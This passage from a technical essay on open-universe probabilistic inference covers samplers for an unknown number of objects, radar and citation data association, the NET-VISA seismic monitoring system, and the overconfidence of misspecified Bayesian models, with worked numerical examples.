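Starting with no sources, the program recovered the number of binaries in simulated data containing 143 and 866 binaries, although overlapping signals and incomplete exploration still affected the estimates of sources and noise. A larger run with 16,435 binaries (131,480 parameters) completed 15 million steps in about 16 hours with 3 gigabytes of memory. The computation is therefore feasible at this scale, but because the run started from the true values, it did not test whether the sampler could find that many binaries by itself.

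*Massively parallel transdimensional sampling with data assimilation* (2026) instead uses a relative of the particle filter. The method maintains a population of samples and, when more data arrive, can reuse the results from a shorter observing period. The LISA test was a proof of concept with ten simulated binaries.

### Compiled code and learned proposals

*Unifying Logic and Probability* states that generic inference for first-order languages "remains too slow" and that most real applications need a special-purpose proposal. The seismic monitoring system described in the next section has its own algorithm.

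Some of the slowness is overhead, because an interpreter consults a general description of the model at every step to find out which variables depend on which. *Swift* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes a compiler that combines a BLOG model with a sampling algorithm and produces C++ code specific to that pair. The table compares the compiled code with the fastest of three other systems (BLOG's own engine, Church and Figaro) on two open-universe models, in seconds per million samples.

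| Model | Sampler | Fastest other system | Swift | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urn with up to 20 balls, 10 draws | Likelihood weighting | 176 | 0.54 | 326× |
| Urn with up to 20 balls, 10 draws | Metropolis–Hastings | 30.4 | 0.40 | 75× |
| Mixture with an unknown number of clusters | Likelihood weighting | 235 | 1.1 | 214× |
| Mixture with an unknown number of clusters | Metropolis–Hastings | 62.2 | 0.60 | 103× |

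Most of the gain seems to come from removing overhead. Wu and colleagues switched off individual optimisations and found comparatively small effects. Skipping unneeded variables made likelihood weighting at most 1.7 times faster, and using a running count to track which variables the current world still needs made Metropolis–Hastings at most 2.3 times faster.

Compilation makes each sample faster to compute but does not reduce the number of samples needed. A sampler that cannot switch from "plane" to "helicopter" still cannot do so when it runs a hundred times as fast.

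A neural network can reduce the number of samples needed. Trained on simulated worlds and the data they produce, it learns to guess which objects produced new data, and the sampler can use these guesses as proposals. In the birth example, the sampler instead proposed an object within 10 kilometres of the unexplained blip. *Joint Flow-Matching Posteriors for Overlapping LISA Galactic Binaries* suggests that a network's posterior for one part of the data could supply proposals, or a starting state, for the full LISA analysis.

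*SlotFlow-GB* (2026) presents a network for an unknown number of overlapping binaries and experiments with refining its output using the likelihood. The refinement experiment adjusts one binary while holding six others at their true values, so it tests how quickly a sampler can improve the estimate for one source. It does not address the harder question of how many sources there are.

Metropolis–Hastings converges to the same posterior for any proposal that can eventually reach every possible world, so a network's poor guesses slow the sampler but do not bias the final result. However, if the network never proposes faint binaries and no other move creates them, the sampler will never find any. Mixing in occasional proposals from the prior restores the guarantee, but a run of realistic length may still miss the binaries. If one skips the sampler and takes the network's output as the posterior,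 the network's mistakes remain in the result.

### Exact inference

Exact methods have no sampling error, and the most promising way to make them practical with many objects is to exploit symmetry. Lifted inference does this by calculating a result for one representative object and raising it to the power of the number of objects like it. The earthquake probability 3ⁿ/(3ⁿ + 4ⁿ) in the section on BLOG came from this shortcut.

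The shortcut needs a value for n. *Exploring Unknown Universes in Probabilistic Relational Models* (Braun and Möller, 2020) proposes a distribution over population sizes, with a separate lifted calculation for each size. Suppose a region has two or four houses with equal probability, and during an earthquake each alarm independently stays silent with probability 0.4. The probability that no alarm sounds is 0.4² = 0.16 with two houses and 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026 with four, so the overall probability is their average, about 0.093.

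In Braun and Möller's example, the sizes go up to 2,000 in steps of 100. To save time, they let the modeller leave out sizes whose probability falls below a threshold. That is sensible for a quick answer, but an omitted size cannot be restored, even if the data support it.

Data also destroy symmetry, because once every aircraft has its own blips, no two are interchangeable and one can no longer represent the others. Tractability also depends on the form of the rules. According to *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes*, the 2025 paper that introduced the k generic names, the usual exact approach is tractable only for certain rules with two variables, and researchers believe it is intractable for some with three.

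The 2025 paper avoids this limit by calculating bounds on a probability instead of the probability itself. Under one rule in its example, two people in a love triangle over a third are at war with probability at least 0.75. Under another, everyone except Antony and Cleopatra is certainly in a love triangle with Antony over Cleopatra. So Octavian, whom neither rule mentions, is at war with Antony with probability at least 0.75.

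To prove a bound, the method assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction. It tries to combine the assumptions with squared expressions so that the total is −1, which is a contradiction because each part must have an average of at least zero. Standard optimisation algorithms can search all such combinations up to a chosen degree (the highest power that may appear). Expressions that differ only in their generic names share a single unknown, which keeps the search small. The paper proves that if k generic names lead to no contradiction at the chosen degree, an infinite supply would not either.

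The running time is polynomial only if k and the degree stay fixed. With c named objects, a rule can have up to (c + k)ᵏ instances. For 50 named objects, that is about 149,000 when k is 3 and 31 billion when k is 6. Every quantity must also have a known limit on its size. Some true bounds have no proof at the chosen degree, and one cannot tell in advance what degree will be enough.

For a BLOG modeller, the most serious restriction is that the method cannot express independence. In the urn, the probability that two given balls are both blue is exactly 1/4 because their colours are independent. Without independence, we can conclude only that this probability lies between 0 and 1/2. All the urn posteriors above relied on independence, so the method could at best bound them.

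## How observations are matched to aircraft, publications and earthquakes

Data association means deciding which object, if any, produced each observation. There are five ways to group three observations by source: all three come from one object, each comes from a different object, or two come from one object and the third from another, which can happen in three ways. Ten observations can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and twenty in about 5 × 10¹³.

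Knowledge of the sensor rules out many of these. An aircraft produces at most one blip per rotation of the radar, so if the twenty blips come from two rotations of ten each, each blip is either single or paired with one from the other rotation. That leaves 234,662,231 groupings, not counting the different ways to label single blips as false alarms.

### The cost of finding the best match

With only two rotations, a computer can find the best grouping without trying them all. Each possible pair has a score, and finding the set of pairs with the highest total score is the assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve in time proportional to the cube of the number of blips.

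A third rotation makes the problem much harder. Suppose the physics allows only certain triples of blips, one from each rotation, to come from the same aircraft. Deciding whether some set of these triples uses every blip exactly once is called three-dimensional matching, which Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. A tracker that always found the best explanation of three rotations could also solve this problem, so no such tracker can run in polynomial time unless P = NP.

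Computing the probability that blip 3 came from aircraft 2 is harder still, because it requires adding up the probabilities of all the matchings that pair them. Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that even counting the complete matchings between two sets is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. *Unifying Logic and Probability* calls exact inference for the standard tracking model "provably intractable", but adds that Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of samplers that includes Metropolis–Hastings, typically works well in practice.

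The hardness results concern the worst case. If twenty blips form ten well-separated pairs, a tracker can decide each pair independently. Matching is difficult when aircraft fly close together or false alarms are dense.

### Multiple-hypothesis tracking

Donald Reid's multiple-hypothesis tracker, published in 1979, keeps a list of competing explanations and extends each one after every rotation of the radar. It first predicts where the known aircraft should now be, then lists every way to account for the new blips. Each blip may come from a known aircraft, come from a new aircraft or be a false alarm. A known aircraft without a blip counts as a missed detection. The tracker calculates the probability of each extended explanation and discards the unlikely ones.

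Suppose a tracker is following one aircraft along a 100-kilometre line and predicts a blip at kilometre 50, with a standard error of 1 kilometre. The next rotation shows blips at kilometres 50 and 52. The radar detects an aircraft with probability 0.9. False alarms have a density of 0.01 per kilometre and new aircraft a density of 0.001, or 0.0009 after allowing for missed detections. If the blip at 50 is the known aircraft and the blip at 52 is a false alarm, the weight of this match is 0.9 × 0.399 × 0.01 = 0.0036, where 0.399 is the height of the bell curve at its centre. The height falls to 0.054 two kilometres from the centre.

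| Blip at km 50 | Blip at km 52 | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known aircraft | False alarm | 0.003591 | 0.806 |
| False alarm | Known aircraft | 0.000486 | 0.109 |
| Known aircraft | New aircraft | 0.000323 | 0.073 |
| New aircraft | Known aircraft | 0.000044 | 0.010 |
| Not the known aircraft (four explanations) | Not the known aircraft | 0.000012 | 0.003 |

The tracker can wait for more data before choosing an explanation. Suppose the aircraft barely move between rotations, and the next rotation again shows blips at 50 and 52. If the first blip at 52 was a false alarm, the new one must be another false alarm in the same place, which has density 0.01. A real second aircraft would produce the new blip with density 0.9 × 0.399, or about 0.36. The explanation in the third row, which started out 11 times less probable than the one in the first row, is now about three times more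 probable.

However, waiting to decide how blips match aircraft makes the number of possible explanations grow quickly. With two blips per rotation, each explanation can be extended in at least eight ways, so ten rotations generate more than a billion explanations. Trackers therefore keep only the best explanations, perhaps a few hundred, or commit to a single explanation of everything older than a few rotations.

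If the tracker in the example had kept only the top two rows, it would have rescaled their probabilities to 0.88 and 0.12 and assigned zero probability to there being a second aircraft. It could still start a new track from the later blip, but it could not use the first sighting as evidence for that track. Pruning causes more lasting errors when two aircraft cross. Suppose that just after the crossing the tracker keeps only an explanation with the wrong identities, and a rotor flash later reveals which one is the helicopter. The tracker can't use the flash to correct the identities because it has already discarded the explanation that had them right.

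### Tracking with an intensity

Random-finite-set filters treat the aircraft as one random set whose size and members are uncertain. The simplest, Ronald Mahler's probability hypothesis density filter of 2003, stores only an intensity instead of the list of explanations. The intensity is the expected number of aircraft per kilometre at each point on the line.

The filter predicts the intensity at the next rotation by shifting it according to the expected motion, reducing it for aircraft that may have left, and adding some for new arrivals. It then updates the prediction by multiplying the intensity by the probability of a missed detection, 0.1 in the example, and adding intensity for each blip. To calculate the amount to add, it divides one aircraft's worth of intensity among the blip's possible sources, in proportion to how well each explains the blip, and leaves out the share for false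 alarms.

For the blip at kilometre 50, the known aircraft contributes 0.359, a new aircraft 0.0009 and a false alarm 0.01, so the known aircraft accounts for 97% of the total. For the blip at 52, the known aircraft contributes only 0.0486 but still accounts for 82%. Adding 0.1 for a missed detection gives an expected 0.97 + 0.82 + 0.1 = 1.89 aircraft near kilometre 50. The expected number on the whole line is about 1.9, whereas the full list of explanations gives about 1.1.

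The filter overcounts because it stores only an expected number of one for the known aircraft, not the fact that there is exactly one. It treats the true number as Poisson, which makes two aircraft in the same place quite plausible. A later version also keeps a distribution for the total number, which reduces this error but takes some extra computation.

An intensity also doesn't show which aircraft is which from one rotation to the next. Labelled filters, which Ba-Tuong Vo and Ba-Ngu Vo introduced in 2013, give each aircraft a permanent label made up of the time it appeared and a number, much like BLOG's record of an object's origin. But these filters again need a weighted list of explanations, which has to be pruned.

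In 2020 Michael Beard, Ba-Tuong Vo and Ba-Ngu Vo used a labelled filter to track more than a million simulated objects at once. The result is better evidence about how much computation the filter needs than about its accuracy in the field, because a radar operator has to estimate the detection probability and the false-alarm rate, which the designer of a simulation knows exactly.

The standard tracking model also assumes that aircraft move independently. *Unifying Logic and Probability* lists formation flying, unknown destinations, take-offs and landings as complications that require only small changes to an open-universe model and no new mathematics. A model that includes formation flying could infer an aircraft that has produced no blip. If four aircraft usually fly in a diamond and the radar shows only three corners, the fourth aircraft is probably at the remaining corner.

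### Matching citations and death records

A radar tracker can use the fact that each aircraft produces at most one blip per rotation, but citation matching has no such limit because a publication may have any number of citations.

In the citation model of Pasula and colleagues, researchers have names and write papers with titles, and people who cite a paper combine the names and the title into a string, with errors. A version that allowed several authors per paper learned its parameters without labelled examples. According to *Unifying Logic and Probability*, this version's error rate on four standard test sets was two to three times lower than that of CiteSeer, the index that had listed more than 120 books by Russell and Norvig.

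The model splits each citation into author names and title while it infers which citations refer to the same paper, and each task helps with the other. For instance, it may be unclear where the author list ends in a badly punctuated citation. If three clearer citations refer to the same paper, they establish the title, which leaves only one sensible way to split the unclear one. The model splits each citation more accurately when the paper has more citations.

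Pasula's samplers produce many possible matchings instead of one, which matters when the aim is to count distinct objects. Take three death records, A, B and C, and suppose a model gives these invented probabilities:

| Grouping | People | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C are one person | 1 | 0.50 |
| A and B are one person, C another | 2 | 0.30 |
| B and C are one person, A another | 2 | 0.05 |
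| A and C are one person, B another | 2 | 0.05 |
| All three are different | 3 | 0.10 |

Each pair of records probably matches (the probability is 0.80 for A and B and 0.55 for each of the other pairs). A program that links every probable pair therefore reports one person, but the expected number is 1.6. For 100 independent triples like this one, the program would report 100 people, while the model would estimate 160, with a standard deviation of about 7. The true uncertainty is larger in real lists, where errors are rarely independent because the same misspelled place name or missing birth date can affect thousands of records.

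Human-rights researchers face this problem when several groups document the same war. In 2018 Beidi Chen, Anshumali Shrivastava and Rebecca Steorts estimated that 191,874 distinct, identifiable people, give or take 1,772, appeared on overlapping lists of deaths in the Syrian conflict. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group had separately arrived at 191,369.

Their estimator uses a fast hashing step to find pairs of records that look similar, then estimates the number of distinct people from those pairs, without a full Bayesian model of the records. Some shortcut of this kind is unavoidable, because 300,000 records form about 45 billion pairs.

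The margin of 1,772 does not cover deaths that nobody recorded. The overlap between lists can help estimate those, but only if the names are matched correctly. Suppose one list has 1,000 people, another has 800, and 400 people are on both. The first list then contains half of the people on the second. If the lists are independent, it should also contain half of all the deaths, so the estimate is 2,000 deaths. But if the matching step misses 100 of the 400 shared names, the estimate rises to 2,667.

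### A model of the world's earthquakes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, and the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect them. At its data centre in Vienna, one program marks arrivals, the moments when the shaking at a station rises well above its recent average. Another program, Global Association, groups arrivals from different stations into events.

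In 2010, Arora, Russell and colleagues described this grouping as a data association problem like those in tracking, in *Global seismic monitoring as probabilistic inference*. They based their model on BLOG's aircraft example, with earthquakes and explosions in place of aircraft and arrivals in place of blips. The existing software missed nearly a third of the events in the relevant magnitude range, and about half of the events it reported were spurious.

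*NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) describes a fuller version of the model. The number of events follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 4.6 per hour. Magnitudes start at 2, and events become ten times rarer with each additional unit of magnitude. Each event sends out up to 14 kinds of wave, called phases, and each phase causes at most one arrival at each station. The probability of an arrival depends on the phase, the station, and the event's magnitude, depth and distance. For stations with little data, the model's estimates rely partly on the average of the other stations.

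A standard table of travel times predicts when each phase should arrive. The model describes the errors in these predictions with a heavy-tailed Laplace distribution instead of a bell curve. For the same standard deviation, an error of four standard deviations is about 18 times as probable under the Laplace distribution, so the model can still match a somewhat late arrival to an event.

Stations that detect nothing also provide evidence. If three stations would each have detected a proposed event with probability 0.95 and none did, the event's probability is multiplied by 0.05³, or 0.000125. Classical methods typically use only the arrivals to locate an event.

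Some arrivals do not come directly from an event. Each station produces false alarms at its own rate, and any arrival may set off further ones as the shaking dies down. These later arrivals, known as coda, make up as much as half of the total. They resemble the arrival that triggered them, so a model without coda would infer extra events that did not happen to explain them.

The prior on location is the most delicate part of the model for a treaty monitor. With probability 0.999, an event's location is drawn from a smoothed map of past earthquakes, and with probability 0.001 it is drawn uniformly from the Earth's surface. A government could choose a test site where earthquakes never happen, and the prior density there can be as little as a thousandth of the uniform density.

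Good arrivals outweigh this penalty. In one of the paper's examples, a faint event near New Zealand, an arrival at a single Australian station had a log score of about 13, favouring a real event over a false alarm by a factor of roughly 440,000. For the North Korean nuclear test of February 2013, the location prior contributed −12.7 to a total log score of 821.5. *Unifying Logic and Probability* reports that NET-VISA placed that test 0.75 kilometres from the tunnel entrance. The prior could matter more for a small explosion that only two or three stations detect.

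### Searching for the events

NET-VISA searches for the single most probable set of events. Arora and colleagues concede that this is "not fully Bayesian in spirit", but it produces a list in the same form as the old system's, which makes the two easy to compare. Because the output is a single set of events, it doesn't include a posterior for the number of events.

The search handles half an hour of data at a time, plus the time the slowest waves need to arrive, and then moves forward by 15 minutes. It begins by treating every new arrival as false or coda. From there it proceeds as follows:

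- A birth move works backwards from one arrival. The arrival's direction and steepness indicate where the wave came from, if it was a direct wave from a surface event. The program tries locations within 5 degrees of that point, at two magnitudes, and keeps the event that best explains all the available arrivals. It repeats this until no new event is more probable than the alternative in which its arrivals are false or coda.
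- The program then makes 1,000 rounds of improvements. In each round, it reassigns every arrival to the event and phase that explain it best, and tries 100 small random changes to each event's location, depth, time and magnitude.
- A death move deletes any event that has become less probable than its absence, and a last round of improvements reassigns the arrivals that this frees.

The birth and death moves resemble those in the section on sampling, but the program almost always accepts only improvements, so it is not guaranteed to converge to the posterior. In the researchers' tests, it was nevertheless faster and more accurate than simple Markov chain Monte Carlo. It took four and a half days to process one week of data on a single processor core.

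Reporting only the best explanation can mislead when another is nearly as good. For the faint event near New Zealand, the posterior had two separate peaks. NET-VISA reported only the higher one, which was about 2 degrees from the analysts' location.

### Fewer missed events

In 2009 the network recorded 27,294 events of magnitude 3 to 4. According to *Unifying Logic and Probability*, the existing automated bulletin missed 27.4% of them (about 7,500) and NET-VISA missed 11.1% (about 3,000).

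A comparison for one week in March 2009 shows where the gain came from. The stations recorded about 120,000 arrivals that week, from which the centre's analysts identified 832 events. Arora and colleagues counted an event as found if a program placed an event within 5 degrees and 50 seconds of it. The table groups the events by the largest gap in direction between the stations that detected them. A gap above 270 degrees means all those stations lay within a quarter of the compass, which makes an event hard to locate.

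| Largest gap (degrees) | Events | Found by existing system | Found by NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | 55 | 100% | 100% |
| 90–180 | 260 | 93.5% | 96.5% |
| 180–270 | 273 | 59.7% | 88.3% |
| 270–360 | 244 | 48.8% | 77.0% |

The old method, Global Association, works about as well as NET-VISA when stations surround an event. NET-VISA's extra information, such as the location prior and which stations detected nothing, helps most when there are few arrivals. NET-VISA also links arrivals that the old rules excluded. For example, Global Association accepts a certain slower wave only if it has also matched the faster wave that precedes it to the event, while NET-VISA allows for the station having missed the faster one.

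NET-VISA found 5 of the 12 events between 500 and 600 kilometres deep, compared with 7 for the old system, though 12 events are too few to support a firm conclusion. The model treats all depths down to 700 kilometres as equally likely, so it doesn't use what seismologists know about where deep earthquakes occur.

### Checking the extra events

NET-VISA also reported events that the analysts had not. These count as errors when measured against the analysts' bulletin, although some might be real earthquakes that the analysts missed. Arora and colleagues therefore compared both NET-VISA's events and the analysts' bulletin with regional bulletins, which draw on many more stations in their own areas.

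| Region | Events in regional bulletin | Found by analysts | Found by NET-VISA | NET-VISA events confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental United States | 132 | 3.0% | 14.4% | 90.5% |
| Kazakhstan | 65 | 16.9% | 29.2% | 70.4% |
| Italy | 96 | 1.0% | 2.1% | 66.7% |
| Japan | 1,565 | 1.9% | 2.2% | 83.3% |

In the United States, NET-VISA found 19 of the 132 events and the analysts found 4. Both used the global network, which is too sparse to pick up most small earthquakes.

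With 132 events in a week, a randomly chosen moment has about a 2% chance of falling within 50 seconds of one, so coincidence cannot explain a confirmation rate of 90.5%. Japan had 1,565 events, and the same calculation gives about 23%, ignoring location. The Japanese figures are therefore weaker evidence, and they also show little gain. In Kazakhstan, 30% of NET-VISA's events and 27% of the analysts' events had no match, so either the regional bulletin was incomplete or both lists contained errors.

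NET-VISA inferred one of the confirmed events, in central Asia, from arrivals at three stations. It placed the event roughly 100 kilometres from the regional network's location, with an origin time about three seconds later. Neither the old system nor the analysts had reported the event.

The data centre ran its own evaluation over three months in 2012, using its more selective Reviewed Event Bulletin, which requires detections at three or more primary stations. Of the 7,898 events in that bulletin, the old system matched 5,921 and NET-VISA matched 6,814. NET-VISA therefore missed 45% fewer events than the old system, compared with about 60% fewer in the researchers' own test. About half of the events on each automatic list had no match in the bulletin. Some of these were false, and others were probably real events that too few primary stations had detected.

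The centre also tested NET-VISA on the 27 hours after the March 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan. NET-VISA matched 862 of 1,078 reviewed events, compared with 747 for the old system, and only 14 of the events it reported had no match. It needed a machine with 160 processor cores to keep up. The model's assumption that events occur independently also fit this period poorly, since aftershocks near Tohoku alone were five times as frequent as earthquakes normally are worldwide.

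### From supplement to starting point

Since January 2018, all the centre's analysts have reviewed the old system's events first and then any others that NET-VISA proposes. In the first 1,200 days, they recorded 4.6% more events than in the 1,200 days before, or about seven more a day.

In 2025, Working Group B, the body responsible for verification, approved the use of NET-VISA's list as the new starting point for the analysts' work in provisional operations (CTBTO, 2026). Operations are provisional because the treaty has not entered into force. The approval came 16 years after the project began.

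The approved version learns its parameters from five to ten years of data and keeps them for a year or longer. Earlier versions relearned many of them every week from the latest two months of data, and errors during training could disrupt operations, according to *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025). Stability is a better argument for the change than accuracy, which improved only slightly. The paper reports that the share of reference events found rose from 0.770 to 0.780, and that a combined error measure, in which a missed event counts about ten times as much as a false one, fell from 0.233 to 0.228.

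Once analysts start from NET-VISA's list, their bulletin will become a less independent test of NET-VISA. They will review the events it proposes but will have to find the ones it misses by other means. Until now, this bias has favoured the old system. NET-VISA is also trained on the analysts' past bulletins, so its own tendencies could gradually enter its training data. Regional networks provide a test that avoids the problem, but not in the open ocean or in countries that do not share their data.

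### Known types and hand-built searches

The trackers, the citation model and NET-VISA can all add objects that nobody listed, but only objects of types their designers included. Their inference methods are also specific to the type of object. NET-VISA's birth move works because a seismic wave carries information about its direction and distance. Citations carry no comparable information, so a sampler for them needs moves that split and merge publications instead.

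When a model omits a type of source, the observations from that source can look like an extra object, as happened with the first version of NET-VISA. It did not model coda arrivals, and it included only 14 of the more than 100 phases in the standard catalogue. Together, the arrivals it did not cover often looked like a second event at almost the same place and time as the real one. Arora and colleagues dealt with these "shadow" events by deleting the weaker of any two events within 5 degrees and 50 seconds of each other, a rule that would also delete a genuine aftershock. The 2013 version added coda. The researchers could recognise the problem and add the missing type by hand because seismologists already knew what coda was.

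## How a model fails silently when an object is missing from it

NET-VISA's shadow events were easy to spot because each one appeared very close to a real event. A missing source is often harder to notice. When a model leaves out an object, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the explanations the model includes, and one of them can end up with nearly all of it.

### A reading from an unlisted helicopter

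Suppose a closed-universe model contains two helicopters, hovering at kilometres 0 and 10 along a straight line. A sensor returns one reading, and the model treats each helicopter as equally likely to be its source. Measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 kilometre. The reading is 4, and it came from a third helicopter at kilometre 4 that the model does not contain.

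| Possible source | Prior | Distance from reading | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter at km 0 | 0.5 | 4 standard deviations | 0.000134 | 99.995% |
| Helicopter at km 10 | 0.5 | 6 standard deviations | 0.000000006 | 0.005% |

An error of four standard deviations or more occurs about once in 16,000 readings, so kilometre 0 is a very poor explanation. Kilometre 10 is a worse one, by a factor of about 22,000, and the posterior depends only on that factor. The bell curve's height falls off as e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance in standard deviations, so the two likelihoods are proportional to e⁻⁸ and e⁻¹⁸. The posterior probability of kilometre 0 is

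e⁻⁸ / (e⁻⁸ + e⁻¹⁸) = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹⁰) = 0.99995.

The factor e⁻⁸, about 0.0003, measures how badly even the better explanation fits. Both hypotheses share it, so it cancels in the posterior. It still affects the average likelihood, the number by which Bayes' rule divides, which is 0.000067 here, compared with 0.2 for a reading of exactly 0 or 10. But a user who looks only at the posterior never sees this average, and Metropolis–Hastings never computes it because the algorithm uses only ratios.

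More data make the error worse. If the sensor takes further readings that are known to share a source, each reading of 4 multiplies the odds in favour of kilometre 0 by another 22,000, so after two readings the odds are about 485 million to one. Real readings from the third helicopter would scatter around 4, and about 16% of them would fall above 5 and favour kilometre 10, but the average of ten readings would exceed 5 less than 0.1% of the time.

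Confidence can even be highest where the fit is worst. A reading of exactly 0 favours the helicopter at kilometre 0 by odds of e⁵⁰. A reading of −20 favours the same helicopter by odds of e²⁵⁰, even though that helicopter, the nearest one, is twenty standard deviations away.

### Convergence on the least wrong answer

The helicopters illustrate a general result about which parameter setting the posterior favours when a model is misspecified. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters gives the distribution that produced the data.

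The Kullback–Leibler divergence, written D(g‖f), measures how far a model's distribution f is from the true distribution g. It is the average of log g(x) − log f(x) over data x drawn from g. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, it equals half the squared distance between their centres.

Each reading x changes the log odds in favour of kilometre 0 by log f₀(x) − log f₁₀(x), where f₀ and f₁₀ are the distributions of readings from the two listed helicopters. The average change is D(g‖f₁₀) − D(g‖f₀). The table gives this average for several positions of the real source.

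| Real source | Divergence from km 0 | Divergence from km 10 | Average gain per reading in log odds for km 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| km 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| km 4 | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| km 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| km −20 | 200 | 450 | 250 |

Only the difference between the two divergences affects the posterior. The posterior can therefore concentrate on one hypothesis faster in a model whose best hypothesis has a divergence of 200 than in one whose best hypothesis is true.

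Berk gave the original version of the result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). As data accumulate, the posterior becomes confined to the parameter values with the smallest divergence, a set Berk called the asymptotic carrier. The carrier contains only the true value if the model is correct, but may contain several values if the model is wrong. Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles into a stable division among them. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proved a similar theorem for models with infinitely many parameters and showed how quickly the posterior concentrates.

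These theorems hold only under certain conditions, and a large model can behave worse than they suggest. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a classification problem, studied by Peter Grünwald and John Langford in 2007, with infinitely many candidate distributions. So many of these are bad that the posterior puts most of its probability on a bad one however much data arrives, although which one keeps changing.

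When a model leaves out an object, its best-fitting answer can be far from every real object. Suppose a tracker assumes there is only one helicopter, at an unknown position, but the readings come equally often from two, at kilometres 0 and 10. The single bell curve that fits these readings best is centred at kilometre 5. After 100 readings, the posterior is centred near there with a standard deviation of 0.1 kilometres, so the tracker reports a precise position where there is no helicopter.

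The stated precision is also wrong. The average of 100 such readings varies by about 0.5 kilometres from one data set to the next, five times the reported error. The 95% interval therefore contains kilometre 5, the best answer this model can give, only about 30% of the time. Jewson describes the same problem more generally, noting that the width of a misspecified model's posterior no longer matches how much the estimate varies. More data reduce the influence of a poor prior but generally do not fix a misspecified likelihood.

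The least wrong answer can still be useful. If an operator only wants to know which listed helicopter is nearer to the source of the reading at kilometre 4, the one at kilometre 0 is correct. But unless one of the two listed helicopters produced the reading, 99.995% is not the probability that this one did.

### Certainty when two answers are equally wrong

If the unlisted helicopter hovers at kilometre 5, both hypotheses are equally wrong and a sensible posterior would stay near 50%, but the model's posterior rarely does. The log odds follow a random walk in which each reading adds a random step that is zero on average, so they tend to move further from zero as readings accumulate. The model favours one of the two helicopters at random, with a 65% chance of giving it more than 99% probability after one reading and a 96% chance after 100.

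Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, analysed this behaviour with a fair coin. Their model allows only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. With 1,000 tosses, one hypothesis gets a posterior above 0.99 in about 73% of data sets. With a million tosses, this rises to more than 99%. In the limit, each hypothesis gets a posterior of 1 in half the data sets, although the data contain no evidence for either over the other.

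Making one hypothesis slightly better still leaves a problem that takes a lot of data to disappear. When Yang and Zhu replaced 40% with 42%, which is closer to the truth, the worse hypothesis still received a probability above 0.99 in 14.8% of data sets with 1,000 tosses. This happened in more than 1% of data sets at every size from 36 to 11,611 tosses. If both hypotheses err in the same direction, as with 40% and 42%, the better one wins without this problem. A missing object is therefore most likely to produce unstable certainty when it lies between two known ones.

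Biologists have seen similar certainty when using Bayesian methods to infer evolutionary trees from real DNA data. The first such analysis, of five species of great apes, gave its tree a probability of 0.9999. According to Yang and Zhu, probabilities of 100% are now so common that researchers often print only the lower ones. Yet the same data can strongly support conflicting trees when researchers change the assumed model of how DNA evolves. Yang and Zhu's suggestion that equally wrong models may be a major cause is plausible, but their mathematics does not show how much of the overconfidence in published trees such models explain.

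*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) describes the same pattern in model comparison generally, where the posterior often concentrates entirely on one model, which gives the impression of overwhelming support.

### Softer likelihoods

Jewson reviews two common ways to make a posterior less sensitive to a wrong likelihood. One raises the likelihood to a power w below 1, which makes each observation count for less. With w = 0.1, a reading of 4 gives the helicopter at kilometre 0 a probability of 73% instead of 99.995%. But ten readings of 4 bring the probability back to 99.995%.

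The other replaces the bell curve with a heavier-tailed distribution, as NET-VISA does for travel times. Under a Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom, the likelihood of an error d is proportional to 1/(1 + d²). A reading of 4 then favours kilometre 0 by only 37 to 17, a probability of 69%. Ten such readings again raise the probability above 99.9%.

Heavy-tailed errors work well when the missing object produces only a few of the readings. Suppose 99 readings average 0 and one reading, from a bird, is 100. With bell-curve errors, the estimated position of a single helicopter is kilometre 1, with a stated error of 0.1. With heavy-tailed errors, the estimate stays close to 0. But if the missing object produces most of the readings, heavy tails only delay the wrong conclusion, because the model still has no other object to assign those readings to.

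### What an open-universe model can repair

An open-universe model can assign the readings to a new object, so more data can correct the error instead of reinforcing it. Suppose the model gives a prior probability of 1% that a reading came from a third helicopter, whose position is equally likely to be anywhere between kilometres −50 and 50, and divides the other 99% equally between the two known helicopters. After one reading of 4, the probability that it came from the third helicopter is 60%. After a second reading of 4 from the same source, the probability is 99.97%.

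Even if the prior probability of a third helicopter is one in a million, three readings of 4 raise the probability to 99.9%. The closed-universe model sets the prior to zero, so no readings can raise it.

However, this repair works because the missing object is another helicopter. The same readings could also come from an object of a type the model lacks, such as a weather balloon. Or the helicopter at kilometre 0 could have flown to kilometre 4, which the model rules out by assuming that every helicopter hovers in place.

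| Real source of the readings | What the open-universe model infers | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A third helicopter | A third helicopter at km 4 | Nothing |
| A weather balloon | A third helicopter at km 4 | The type of object, and so how it will move |
| The helicopter from km 0, which has moved | A third helicopter at km 4 | The number of helicopters, and which one produced the readings |

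With the balloon, the model is at least right that something is at kilometre 4, so a pilot could avoid it for now. But the model predicts that it will hover, when it will really drift with the wind. With the helicopter that moved, the model includes three helicopters when there are only two, and still places one at kilometre 0, where there is no longer anything.

Adding objects can therefore hide other mistakes in a model. NET-VISA's shadow events arose this way. Cai and colleagues proved that mixture models have the same problem, since the number of components keeps growing when the components have the wrong shape.

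A modeller can add balloons to the model or allow helicopters to fly in it, but someone has to think of these possibilities first. The alternative is to include a catch-all hypothesis for sources that nobody has described.

### The crash in Tempe

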